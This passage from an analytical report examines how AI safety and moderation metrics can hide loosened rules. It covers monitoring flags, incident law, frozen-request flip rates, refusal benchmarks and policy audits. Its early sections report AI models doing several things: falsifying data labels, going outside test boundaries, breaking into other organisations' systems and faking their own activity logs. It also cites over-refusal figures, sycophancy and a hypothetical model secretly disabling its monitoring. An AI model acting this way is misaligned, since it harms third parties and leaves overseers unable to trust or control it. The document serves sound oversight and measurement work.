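One total can conceal movement in both directions. Flags for deception fell, but Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

The result also doesn't establish a longer trend. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 card that Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, so Astra's halving is measured against an already higher rate. It is unclear whether Astra does better than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI warned in the same card that its severity grades are not directly comparable with earlier ones, and by the time of Astra it had increased the number of categories from 6 to 11.

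I therefore think the comparison is fairly good evidence that Astra oversteps less often than Sol on OpenAI's own coding work. OpenAI cautions against using it as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ.

### How much a zero permits

Neither model received a severity-4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. A count of zero can mean that nothing happened, that the monitor missed something, or that what happened didn't fit the category.

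Even with perfect detection, a zero leaves some room for failures. If each trial independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a zero at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and for large *n* the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the upper 95% bound. For 54,218 tasks it is about 0.0055%, or one task in 18,000. A company that ran ten million similar tasks could have about 550 such events and still be within the bound.

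If the monitor catches only a share *d* of real events, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*), so missing half of the events doubles the bound. A count of zero failures is also weaker evidence when the trials repeat the same prompts. Running ten prompts a hundred times each may provide little more evidence than ten trials would, and zero failures in ten trials is compatible with a failure rate of about 26%.

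The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound at 0.015%. Without that explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times the bound.

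Two tests of whether Astra stays within the bounds of a hacking task show a similar contrast. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI planted tempting targets outside the assigned task in very difficult hacking problems, and Astra never attacked them. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute warns that Astra's real behaviour could differ, because it often considered that the setting might be simulated. OpenAI likewise says that the absence of attacks in its test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

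### Legal definitions of an incident

A zero can also result from a legal definition. California's SB 53, which separately makes large developers publish changes to their safety frameworks, requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds:

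- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

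An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". According to Mission Local, the law also didn't cover later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. I find that debatable, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. It is harder to tell whether this materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law sets no numerical threshold for that.

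From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It accepts individual incident reports confidentially, and they are exempt from the state's public-records law. The first yearly report could correctly show no critical safety incidents for a period in which agents from three leading developers got into other organisations' systems. The count could also be low because companies failed to report incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

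The EU's AI Act uses a broader definition in most respects. A "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73* sets out the reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes a separate duty, in Article 55, for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

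Here is how some invented events would probably fare under the two definitions:

| Event | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes control and someone suffers a minor injury | Counts | Doesn't count |
| A model's bad medical advice contributes to one death | Doesn't count | Counts |
| An autonomous cyberattack destroys $200 million of equipment | Doesn't count | Counts |
| A hiring system breaks anti-discrimination law | Doesn't count | Counts |
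| A model secretly disables its monitoring during ordinary work, with no harm so far | Counts if it materially raises catastrophic risk | Doesn't count |

California defines harm more narrowly but counts one kind of near miss. Neither tally could replace the other, and adding them would make little sense.

The EU's wording also leaves a lot to judgement. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this. Under the EU test, the Hugging Face attack might count if it exposed personal data or if intruding on a company's servers is serious harm to property, so two conscientious companies could reach different answers. The European Commission has published draft guidance to clarify the terms, and wants its approach to fit with the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, an international collection of cases.

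### What independent databases add

The AI Incident Database doesn't depend on a developer's severity scale or a state's reporting threshold. It included the Hugging Face attack, using articles from the Guardian, Reuters and Wired, although California's law did not require a report. Anyone can read those articles and disagree with the classification, which isn't possible with an anonymised total.

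An incident database built from press reports misses events that journalists haven't heard about. In July KQED wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from other developers, including Meta, didn't prove they had none. Meta disclosed one within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local later cited a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public before. The database would have included neither event until it was reported. Its total can also rise because reporters have become more interested in AI, so it is a poor measure of trends.

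By November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was calling the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", according to a summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is consistent with the emergency office's view that the attack wasn't reportable, since an event can be known without meeting SB 53's definition.

Asking the organisations that AI agents might have attacked would be the closest equivalent to a crime survey. Hugging Face published its account of the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI publicly linked its models to it. A victim's log doesn't depend on how the developer grades severity, but it won't include any intrusion the victim never noticed.

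## Measurements that hold the rule fixed

To detect a silent loosening, outsiders need figures whose standard stays the same when the company rewrites its policy, as the standard in a victim's log does. A fixed-rule score, for example, applies one version of the policy to every period. Other measurements don't use the company's policy. They either record only what the system did or judge it by a public definition of harm.

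### Frozen requests

The simplest design is to write a set of requests, never change it, and send it to each new version of the system. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for evaluating deployed language models, compare consecutive versions with the statistic

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

where *x* is a request and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for it, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. This is the flip rate. In practice, it is the share of frozen requests whose outcome changes. Shifts in traffic can't affect it because the requests are identical, and the company's rule doesn't enter the formula because the tester records what the system did, not whether it should have.

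Suppose a tester sends 1,000 frozen requests to two versions of a system:

| | New version refuses | New version answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refused | 360 | 40 |
| Old version answered | 40 | 560 |

Both versions refuse 400 requests, so the refusal rate stays at 40%. But the decision changed on 80 requests, so *D* is 8%. Cao measured a similar gap between totals and individual decisions when giving models different personas. For Llama-3.2-3B, a persona moved the refusal rate on harmful requests by 6.4 percentage points on average but changed 12.4% of individual decisions.

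The usual significance test for paired outcomes is McNemar's, which uses only the requests that flipped. If *b* requests went from refused to answered and *c* went the other way, the statistic (with a small correction) is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

If flips in either direction were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In the example it is 0.01, so the test detects no net change. With 60 flips one way and 20 the other, *D* would still be 8%, but the statistic would be 19.

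Weidener and colleagues ran this test on three versions of Claude Opus, using 703 matched trials. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, three trials flipped each way, giving a flip rate of 0.9% and a test statistic of 0.17. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 112 trials flipped towards refusal and one flipped the other way, giving a flip rate of 16% and a test statistic of 107.

Neither number shows which requests flipped, so someone has to read them. If the 40 newly answered requests in the table ask for help with nerve agents and the 40 newly refused ones are about houseplants, the system has become both more dangerous and less helpful. Abbas and colleagues also say that flipped requests need inspection, though they don't treat a flip rate above zero as a failure in itself, since an update may improve some outcomes.

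Reading the flips can also expose a technical fault. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reports results from two OpenAI audio models on identical recordings, because OpenAI replaced one with the other in May 2026, during data collection. When asked an open question about the speaker's age, the old model refused 81.0% of the time. The new one responded on 34.5% of attempts, which implies a refusal rate of about 65.5%. In a table of refusal rates, this would look like a loosening, but none of the new model's responses contained an age. Each response offered help and asked for the recording that the researchers had already sent. The researchers couldn't rule out that the audio had never reached the model.

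Abbas and colleagues themselves point out that if the system answers a request both before and after an update, the flip rate *D* doesn't reflect changes in the answer's content. Like the refusal rate, it therefore misses a switch from general answers to detailed ones. To catch this, the tester also has to grade the answers by a standard that stays the same.

### How much flipping is noise

Refusal is partly random, so a model may refuse some requests on one run and comply on another even if nobody has changed anything. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, running each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. A grading model then labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

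At temperature 0, where the output should barely vary, 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one label over the five runs. At temperature 1, 13% to 24% did. Two runs disagree less often than five. If the five labels split four to one, a random pair differs 40% of the time, and if they split three to two, 60%. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, Larsen's figures imply that two runs of the same model would disagree on about 12% of prompts, so a flip rate of 8% between two versions could be entirely noise.

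The remedy is to run every request several times on each version and compare the flip rate between versions with the flip rate between repeated runs of the same version. The grading model also adds some noise. At least 9 of the 81 prompts that flipped for one model at temperature 0 did so only because the grading was inconsistent.

The noise varies by subject. In a more detailed analysis, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that standard, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Companies are also most likely to adjust their rules on ambiguous subjects, so a tester may need the most repeats where a loosening is most likely.

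Despite the noise, this design has a big practical advantage because outsiders can use it without the company's permission. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites several studies that found commercial models changing after release, often with no notice to users. It also cites newer work on detecting such changes from outside.

### Matched requests at rising risk

A flip rate compares two versions, but both could be bad at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. To measure that ability, a tester needs requests that differ in risk but in as little else as possible.

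RefusalBench, the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, consists of 47 such triples. In one triple, the first request is for a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein. The second request replaces EGFR with a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third replaces it with a toxin made by *Staphylococcus aureus*. Public sources, such as biosafety levels and the American government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, determine which request counts as benign, borderline or dual-use, so a developer can't move the toxin into the benign group by rewriting its own policy.

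Weidener and colleagues summarise the results with Youden's *J*, a statistic for judging diagnostic tests:

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity here is the share of dual-use requests the model refuses, and specificity is the share of benign requests it doesn't refuse. *J* therefore equals the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate. It is 1 when the model refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones, and 0 when it refuses both at the same rate.

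The benchmark covered 19 models, with five trials of each prompt. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Benign requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | All requests refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
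| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |

Grok 4.20 had the highest *J* of all 19 models but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi refused almost everything, so it had the highest refusal rate and a *J* close to zero. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than Opus 4.6 did, but its *J* was 65% lower because it could only add refusals of benign and borderline requests.

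*J* can reveal a loosening that the overall refusal rate hides. If Opus 4.7's extra refusals of benign requests had concealed a fall in refusals of dual-use requests to about 57%, as in the earlier calculation, *J* would have dropped from 0.667 to about −0.20.

However, *J* can also hide offsetting changes. If a developer changed Opus 4.6 so that its refusal rates on benign and dual-use requests both fell by 30 percentage points, *J* would stay at 0.667, although the model would now answer almost a third of the dual-use requests. *J* gives the same weight to a refused enzyme question as to an answered question about a toxin, which is also why Grok scores higher than Opus 4.6 despite answering 18% of the dual-use requests. Readers therefore need the two refusal rates as well as their difference.

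The score also depends on which requests are used to represent dangerous ones. The dual-use prompts in RefusalBench describe legitimate research. When Weidener and colleagues replaced them with 15 openly harmful requests and recalculated *J*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0.132 to 0.922, while GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 0.379 to 0.064. A company could choose whichever version gives it the better score, so it should choose one before seeing the results. A fall in *J* on the dual-use prompts shows that the model has changed, but the change may not be a mistake, since a developer may reasonably decide to help vaccine researchers who work with toxins.

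This design would miss some kinds of loosening. Gemini 3.1 Pro partly complied with 64.3% of the dual-use requests, and counting refusals doesn't measure whether such partial answers are becoming more detailed. The number of prompts is also small. Opus refused all 235 dual-use trials, but these were repeats of 47 prompts. If the repeats add little information, its true failure rate could still be about 6%.

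The tester's set-up has to stay fixed too. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts with five models on a subset of the prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for the other three. A tester who rewrote the system prompt between two versions could easily mistake its effect for a change of policy.

### One sample under two rules

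Both designs so far test requests that somebody invented. To find out what a rule change does to real content, a company can grade one sample twice and publish a comparability ratio like those for causes of death:

*C* = items that violate the new rule / items that violate the old rule

Anderson and colleagues compared how the same 1,852,671 deaths were classified under the ninth and tenth revisions of the International Classification of Diseases, so any difference in the counts came from the rules and not from the illnesses. Viral hepatitis accounted for 1,346 of the deaths under the ninth revision and 1,123 under the tenth, a ratio of 0.83. For septicemia, a severe infection of the blood, the count rose from 17,791 to 21,258, a ratio of 1.19.

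To compare 1998 with 1999, when the new revision took effect, the American public-health agency CDC recommends multiplying the 1998 death rate by the comparability ratio. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* does the same for counts of deaths. Under the new rules, the state's septicemia deaths come to 379 for 1998, compared with 376 counted in 1999. Dividing 379 by the ratio gives an unconverted 1998 count of about 317, so without the conversion, septicemia deaths would have seemed to rise by almost a fifth in one year.

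The same arithmetic works for a platform. In the earlier example, a company dropped type B content from its rule. The first sample contains 100 violating views under the old rule and 60 under the new one, so the ratio is 0.6. Multiplying the old prevalence of 0.10% by 0.6 gives the 0.06% that the company later reported, so the rule change accounts for the entire drop.

Views of type B then doubled, which a ratio calculated from the first sample can't show. Grading the second sample under both rules gives 60 violating views under the new rule and 140 under the old one, a ratio of 0.43. Death statistics don't have this problem, because a disease doesn't spread faster when statisticians reclassify it, but people may well post more of something once a platform allows it. A platform that wants to track this effect should keep grading new samples under the old rule for some time after the change.

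The direction of the regrading also matters. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* reports that Pinterest stores its samples with the versions of the policy, prompt and model behind each label, and periodically relabels old samples to keep its figures comparable. But only relabelling old content under the new rule hides the loosening in the example. Applying the old rule to new content reveals it and is now fairly cheap. Pinterest's researchers put the cost of labelling with a language model at about 95% below that of human review.

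A single ratio can hide changes in both directions. Anderson and colleagues warn that a ratio of 1 doesn't mean that a cause of death was unaffected, because additions and removals may have cancelled out. If a new rule newly permits 30 posts in a sample and newly prohibits 30 others, the ratio is 1 but the flip rate is above zero. Publishing how many items violate only the old rule, only the new rule, and both would reveal these changes. The CDC adds that an overall ratio may not suit particular age, race or sex groups. Similarly, a platform's ratio for English posts may be wrong for Arabic ones.

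The hardest cases are also the most likely to be missing. The software that classified the American deaths rejected more than 450,000 records, and staff coded only 13,703 of those by hand before publication. If a platform's graders set aside the posts they find hardest to judge, the ratio could leave out the borderline posts that a new rule affects most.

Finally, holding the rule fixed requires a grader that doesn't change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-4o acted as the grader. In May 2026 the main effect, a coupling score, averaged 1.176. In June the researchers repeated the experiment with the same protocol and the same dated model name, and the score was exactly zero in all eight runs. They consider a silent update to the model the only plausible explanation. A technical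 fault could perhaps also produce eight exact zeros. This is only one case, but a company can guard against the problem by having the grader relabel a stored set of old items with each measurement.

### Outcomes under a public definition

An outside group can avoid the company's rule altogether by publishing its own definition of harm and counting what meets it. The estimate is the share *p* of a sample of *n* items that the graders judge harmful, with a 95% margin of error of about

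±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, held the rule fixed across two past generations of AI models. They had 26 experienced testers write 726 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, half of them with images. Paid annotators scored each answer from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful" without knowing which model had produced it. They made more than 82,000 ratings, none of which depended on what OpenAI or Anthropic allowed.

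The share of prompts that produced a harmful answer rose from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to about 20% for Sonnet 4.5, and from between 4% and 7% for GPT-4o to about 27% for GPT-5. Both newer models also refused outright much less often. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give safe completions instead of refusals, so fewer refusals were to be expected. But raters who didn't have OpenAI's policy in front of them seem to have found some of the fuller answers harmful.

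The size of the increase is uncertain. Ford and colleagues summarise it as 8 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 10 for Anthropic's, far less than their own rates imply. The panel also shrank from 17 annotators to 12 between the two rounds. If the second panel had only been harsher, every developer's models should have looked worse, but those from Mistral and Alibaba improved slightly.

A survey can ask users whether they received a threat in the past week. The answers depend on what users consider a threat, not on the platform's definition, just as the British Crime Survey didn't depend on police recording rules. But what users consider a threat can change over the years. Surveys also can't reliably detect small changes. If 20% of 2,000 people say yes one year, the next year's figure would have to differ by about 2.5 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

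User reports can't replace a survey. Pinterest's researchers note that people under-report many harms and that some users don't report content they were looking for. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

An outsider sampling content would have to label roughly 118,000 views from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in prevalence from 0.10% to 0.14%. A language model could label that many, but only the platform knows which posts people viewed. Sampling posts instead would measure prevalence among posts rather than among views.

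### A fixed test that missed the change

A test can hold the rule fixed and still fail to detect a loosening. *C-Instrument* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small safety guard, trained to reduce over-refusal, that labels each prompt safe or unsafe before a chatbot reads it. Zhang's main test was XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts in which harmless questions, such as one about killing someone in a video game, share a trigger word with harmful ones. Zhang then ran the guard on three other sets whose labels also stayed the same.

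| Test set | Safe prompts blocked, before → after | Unsafe prompts let through, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 22.4% → 12.8% | 2.5% → 3.0% |
| WildGuardTest, ordinary prompts | 11.4% → 4.3% | 12.8% → 15.5% |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | 10.8% → 6.2% | 26.7% → 32.8% |
| ToxicChat, real user traffic | 5.9% → 4.2% | 14.4% → 21.0% |

On XSTest, the guard blocked far fewer harmless prompts and let through almost no additional unsafe ones. On each of the other sets, it also let noticeably more unsafe prompts through. Youden's *J* wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, because it rises from 0.75 to 0.84 on XSTest but falls from 0.80 to 0.75 on ToxicChat. Zhang concludes that training had traded one kind of error for the other without making the guard better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

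The guard already handled nearly all of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so the test was close to saturated. When a guard becomes more lenient, the first unsafe prompts to get through are the ones it had only narrowly flagged, and an easy test has few of these. In the earlier classifier example, raising the threshold from 50 to 55 nearly doubled the number of missed violations. A test of only violations that score above 70 would have shown no misses at either threshold.

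The training was also partly aimed at the test. Zhang kept XSTest's prompts out of the training data, but used the guard's errors on XSTest to decide how much data to generate initially on each topic. Most of those errors were over-refusals, so the guard's improvement on them is unsurprising. A developer can tune a model to a test without training on its questions, by checking the score after each round and keeping what works. Keeping the test questions secret helps prevent this. Weidener and colleagues don't publish the text of their 15 openly harmful requests, though they withheld it for safety reasons.

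Frozen prompts also become outdated. The typical XSTest prompt is eight words long, and the set lacks the harmful requests disguised as fiction or role play that attackers use. The guard did worst on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts, which include such disguises. No frozen set can include tricks invented after it was made, so Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a permanent set and a fresh one. A developer retiring an old test can run it and its replacement on the same version of the model, much as the statisticians classified the same deaths twice.

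The last problem is sample size. XSTest has only 200 unsafe prompts, so the increase from 2.5% to 3.0% is a change from five missed prompts to six. Six misses out of 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 1.4% to 6.4%, so XSTest can't rule out that the rate doubled. The strength of the evidence from ToxicChat depends on how many of its 2,853 prompts are unsafe, but an increase on all three other sets is hard to attribute to chance.

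This result comes from one small guard trained with one researcher's method, so the effect may not be the same size in large commercial systems. It is still a good reason to distrust a single familiar test as evidence that over-refusal has fallen without weakening safety.

### Which figures withstand a change of rule

The table below ranks the metrics by how reliably each would reveal a loosened rule to a reader who hadn't been told about it. The order is a judgement and concerns rule changes only. Prevalence is closer to harm than a refusal count is, but it ranks below the raw counts because it depends on the current policy and can improve merely because that policy is weaker. A refusal count at least tends to fall when a system refuses less.

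| Rank | Metric | What a looser rule does to it | What can still hide the loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm ratings and surveys under an outside definition | Harm rises if people encounter more of it | Small samples; a change of raters; respondents' changing standards |
| 2 | New samples graded under the old and new rules | The two results differ | A changed grader; offsetting changes, if only the ratio is public |
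| 3 | Flip rate on frozen requests, with the flips read | Requests flip from refused to answered | Random flips; fuller answers; requests missing from the set |
| 4 | Refusal rates on matched requests, with *J* | The dual-use refusal rate falls | Equal falls in both rates, if only *J* is public |
| 5 | Refusal rate standardised to a fixed traffic mix | Falls | Redefined categories |
| 6 | Independent incident databases and victims' logs | More incidents, if the loosening causes any | Events that nobody notices or reports |
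| 7 | Refusal rate, flag rate, share of hand-overs, share of removals made before a complaint | Usually falls | A change in traffic |
| 8 | Counts of refusals, removals, bans and child-safety reports | Usually falls | Growth, repeat attempts and better detection |
| 9 | Prevalence and recall under the rule in force | A higher threshold makes them look worse, a narrower rule better | Both changes at once; a changed grader |
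| 10 | Precision | Usually rises with a higher threshold, may fall with a narrower rule | It leaves out everything that the system missed |
| 11 | Appeals and overturned decisions | Usually fall, which looks like greater accuracy | Nobody appeals against content that stays up |
| 12 | Company incident tallies and monitoring flags | Fall if fewer events meet the definition | Any change in detection, severity grades or counting unit |
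| 13 | Safety and over-refusal scores graded by current policy | The safety score can rise with identical answers | Retraining the model to match the looser rule, which can improve both scores |

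## Auditing the rules, settings and graders directly

Every metric in that ranking can miss a loosened rule. An auditor with access to the company can instead compare complete copies of the safety policy from two dates.

The published rules are the easiest part to obtain, but they can stay the same word for word while the policy loosens. The auditor therefore needs several other things:

| What to obtain | A loosening that leaves the published rules unchanged |
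|---|---|
| Internal guidance | Moderators may now keep a video online if half of it breaks the rules, up from a quarter |
| Scope | A new product launches without the biology classifier |
| Exemptions | Another thousand organisations join a verification programme |
| Thresholds | The score at which the system blocks a request rises from 50 to 55 |
| Routing | Flagged requests go to a more capable second model |
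| Actions | A warning replaces a ban |
| Grader instructions | Graders stop counting partial instructions as violations |
| Model versions | A retrained model refuses less often |

Routing belongs in the table because, as Abbas and colleagues argue, a router determines how much competence, evidence and oversight each request gets. They also warn that a system close to the limit of its computing capacity may switch off a verifier to reduce the load. Switching it off would loosen the policy without anyone editing a rule.

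In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's published specification explicitly discouraged sycophancy (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *SpecEval*). The relevant text had stayed the same. OpenAI attributed the problem to changes such as a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Comparing two snapshots also misses any change the company made and then reversed. The auditor should therefore ask for the log of every change between the two dates.

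### From the archive to the live system

Comparing the two versions line by line comes first because it takes little effort. Changes to text and settings are easy to read. For example, the threshold might have gone from 50 to 55, and the list of exempt organisations might have grown from 40 names to 1,040. With a trained classifier, the comparison shows only that the two files differ, because retraining can change millions of numbers and nobody can tell by reading them whether the classifier has become more lenient.

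The auditor also has to confirm that the archived files are the ones that ran. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing one character changes the hash, and for a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the live system logs the hash of each file it loads, the auditor can hash the archived copy and check that the hashes match. A company that controls both the archive and the log could alter both, so it should send each hash to an outside party as soon as the system creates it.

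A matching hash doesn't prove that the system used the file for every request. Stronger proofs exist for AI models, but they can be slow. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a method called zkLLM takes several minutes to prove that an answer came from a particular model with 13 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) instead compares the model's output with that of a trusted copy run with the same random seed.

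Next, the auditor replays logged requests through the version that originally handled them. This should reproduce the logged outcomes, apart from random variation. If it doesn't, the archive is incomplete. The auditor then runs the same requests through both versions and reads those with different outcomes. In the earlier classifier example, raising the threshold from 50 to 55 would let through 1,954 requests that were previously refused, including 300 violations.

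When several things changed at once, the auditor can replay the logged requests, applying one change at a time, to find out which change let which requests through. But the log contains only what people asked under the rules at the time, and a replay can't show how a conversation would have continued after a different answer.

The auditor then matches each change to an approval and a stated reason. A change without an approval may be an accident or the work of one employee. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An approved change can also have a stated reason that doesn't fit the evidence. If the reason recorded for the new threshold is "fewer false positives", it explains 1,654 of the flipped requests but not the other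 300.

Finally, the auditor sends known violations to the live system, because the earlier checks tested only copies. Suppose the auditor inserts 200 violations typical of those in the classifier example. The system should catch about 168 with the threshold at 50 and about 138 with it at 55. Chance would typically move either number by only 5 to 7, so the auditor could tell which threshold is in use. The same test would also show if the system had switched off a verifier under load.

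The inserted requests have to resemble ordinary traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains that a dishonest provider could otherwise recognise suspicious requests and route them elsewhere. The company should also leave the inserted requests out of its published figures, or the audit would add to the refusal count.

### Pinterest's version records

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes a Pinterest system that already does part of this for its prevalence estimates. Every daily run stores the sampled items, their weights and the label versions mentioned earlier. Someone investigating an odd figure can query those records instead of starting a new study.

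Before Pinterest launches a metric, the metric's language-model grader must agree closely enough with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Later changes to the prompt or the policy need a review by subject experts and a high enough score on a set of expert-labelled items. Pinterest's researchers acknowledge that these checks add overhead, but credit them with "preventing silent metric shifts".

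Pinterest also does a kind of replay. When it updates the risk model that helps choose the sample, it estimates prevalence with both the old and new scores and checks that the results agree within statistical error. If an unusual change in prevalence triggers an alert, staff relabel the same items and send the most influential violations to experts before accepting the change as real.

All of this covers only measurement. The labels don't trigger removals, and Pinterest keeps the grader separate from the models that enforce its rules. If Pinterest raised an enforcement threshold, these records would not contain the new setting, its approval or the reason for it. The records are also kept for a limited time, so an auditor who arrives late may find the old version gone. Outsiders can't inspect them, and Pinterest keeps absolute prevalence for sensitive policies confidential.

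### Proving that a rule grants nothing new

Replay can only test requests that somebody made. For rules that a computer can read, such as who may open which file, there is a way to check every possible request. The question is whether any request exists that the new rules allow and the old ones deny:

New(*x*) and not Old(*x*)

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a tool that answers this question for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS policies consist of statements that allow or deny access. The system denies a request unless some statement allows it, and a statement that denies access always overrides one that allows it. Zelkova translates each policy into a logical formula and compares the formulas using an SMT solver, a program that either finds values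 that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

In one example, a policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. A second policy lets everyone read the whole course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova proves that the second policy allows everything the first one does. The reverse isn't true, because the second policy also lets any stranger read the answers.

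Here is an invented example in which one exemption opens a folder. Members of a course may read the course folder, but students may not read the answers in it. The university then exempts students with the tag "reviewer":

- Old: the requester is a course member, and it is not the case that a student is asking for the answers
- New: the requester is a course member, and it is not the case that a student without the "reviewer" tag is asking for the answers

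Substituting these into the formula leaves a single combination that the new rule allows and the old one denies: a course member who is a student, has the "reviewer" tag and asks for the answers. Swapping the two rules leaves no combination at all, so the new rule is strictly more permissive. Now compare a month of requests for the answers before the change with a month after it:

| | Requests before | Denied before | Requests after | Denied after |
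|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students without the tag | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Students with the tag | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 |

The denial count stays at 400. Replaying the first month's log through the new rule would also show no difference, because no tagged student had asked for the answers that month. The formal comparison detects the loosening before anyone uses it.

Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something it can't handle. When Backes and colleagues described Zelkova, it didn't yet show users an example of a request that two policies treated differently.

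Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) designed Cedar, a newer Amazon language, so that a solver can, in principle, always decide such questions exactly. In their example, a to-do list application doesn't let interns create lists. After someone rewrites the rules more compactly, the tool returns a specific request that now fails, in which an intern called Aaron tries to see the lists he already owns.

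AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives a similar example. A developer splits one photo-sharing rule into three, and the tool reports that the new set is less permissive because owners have lost access to their own private photos. Both examples are accidental restrictions, but the same comparison also detects accidental permissions. The tool can also report that two sets are "incomparable", meaning that each allows something the other denies. This helps auditors because the number of denials could stay the same after such a change.

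AWS customers can check whether an edit to a policy grants new access. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes the check as optional, with a charge for each use. An auditor would want the company to make such a check compulsory and store the result with the approval.

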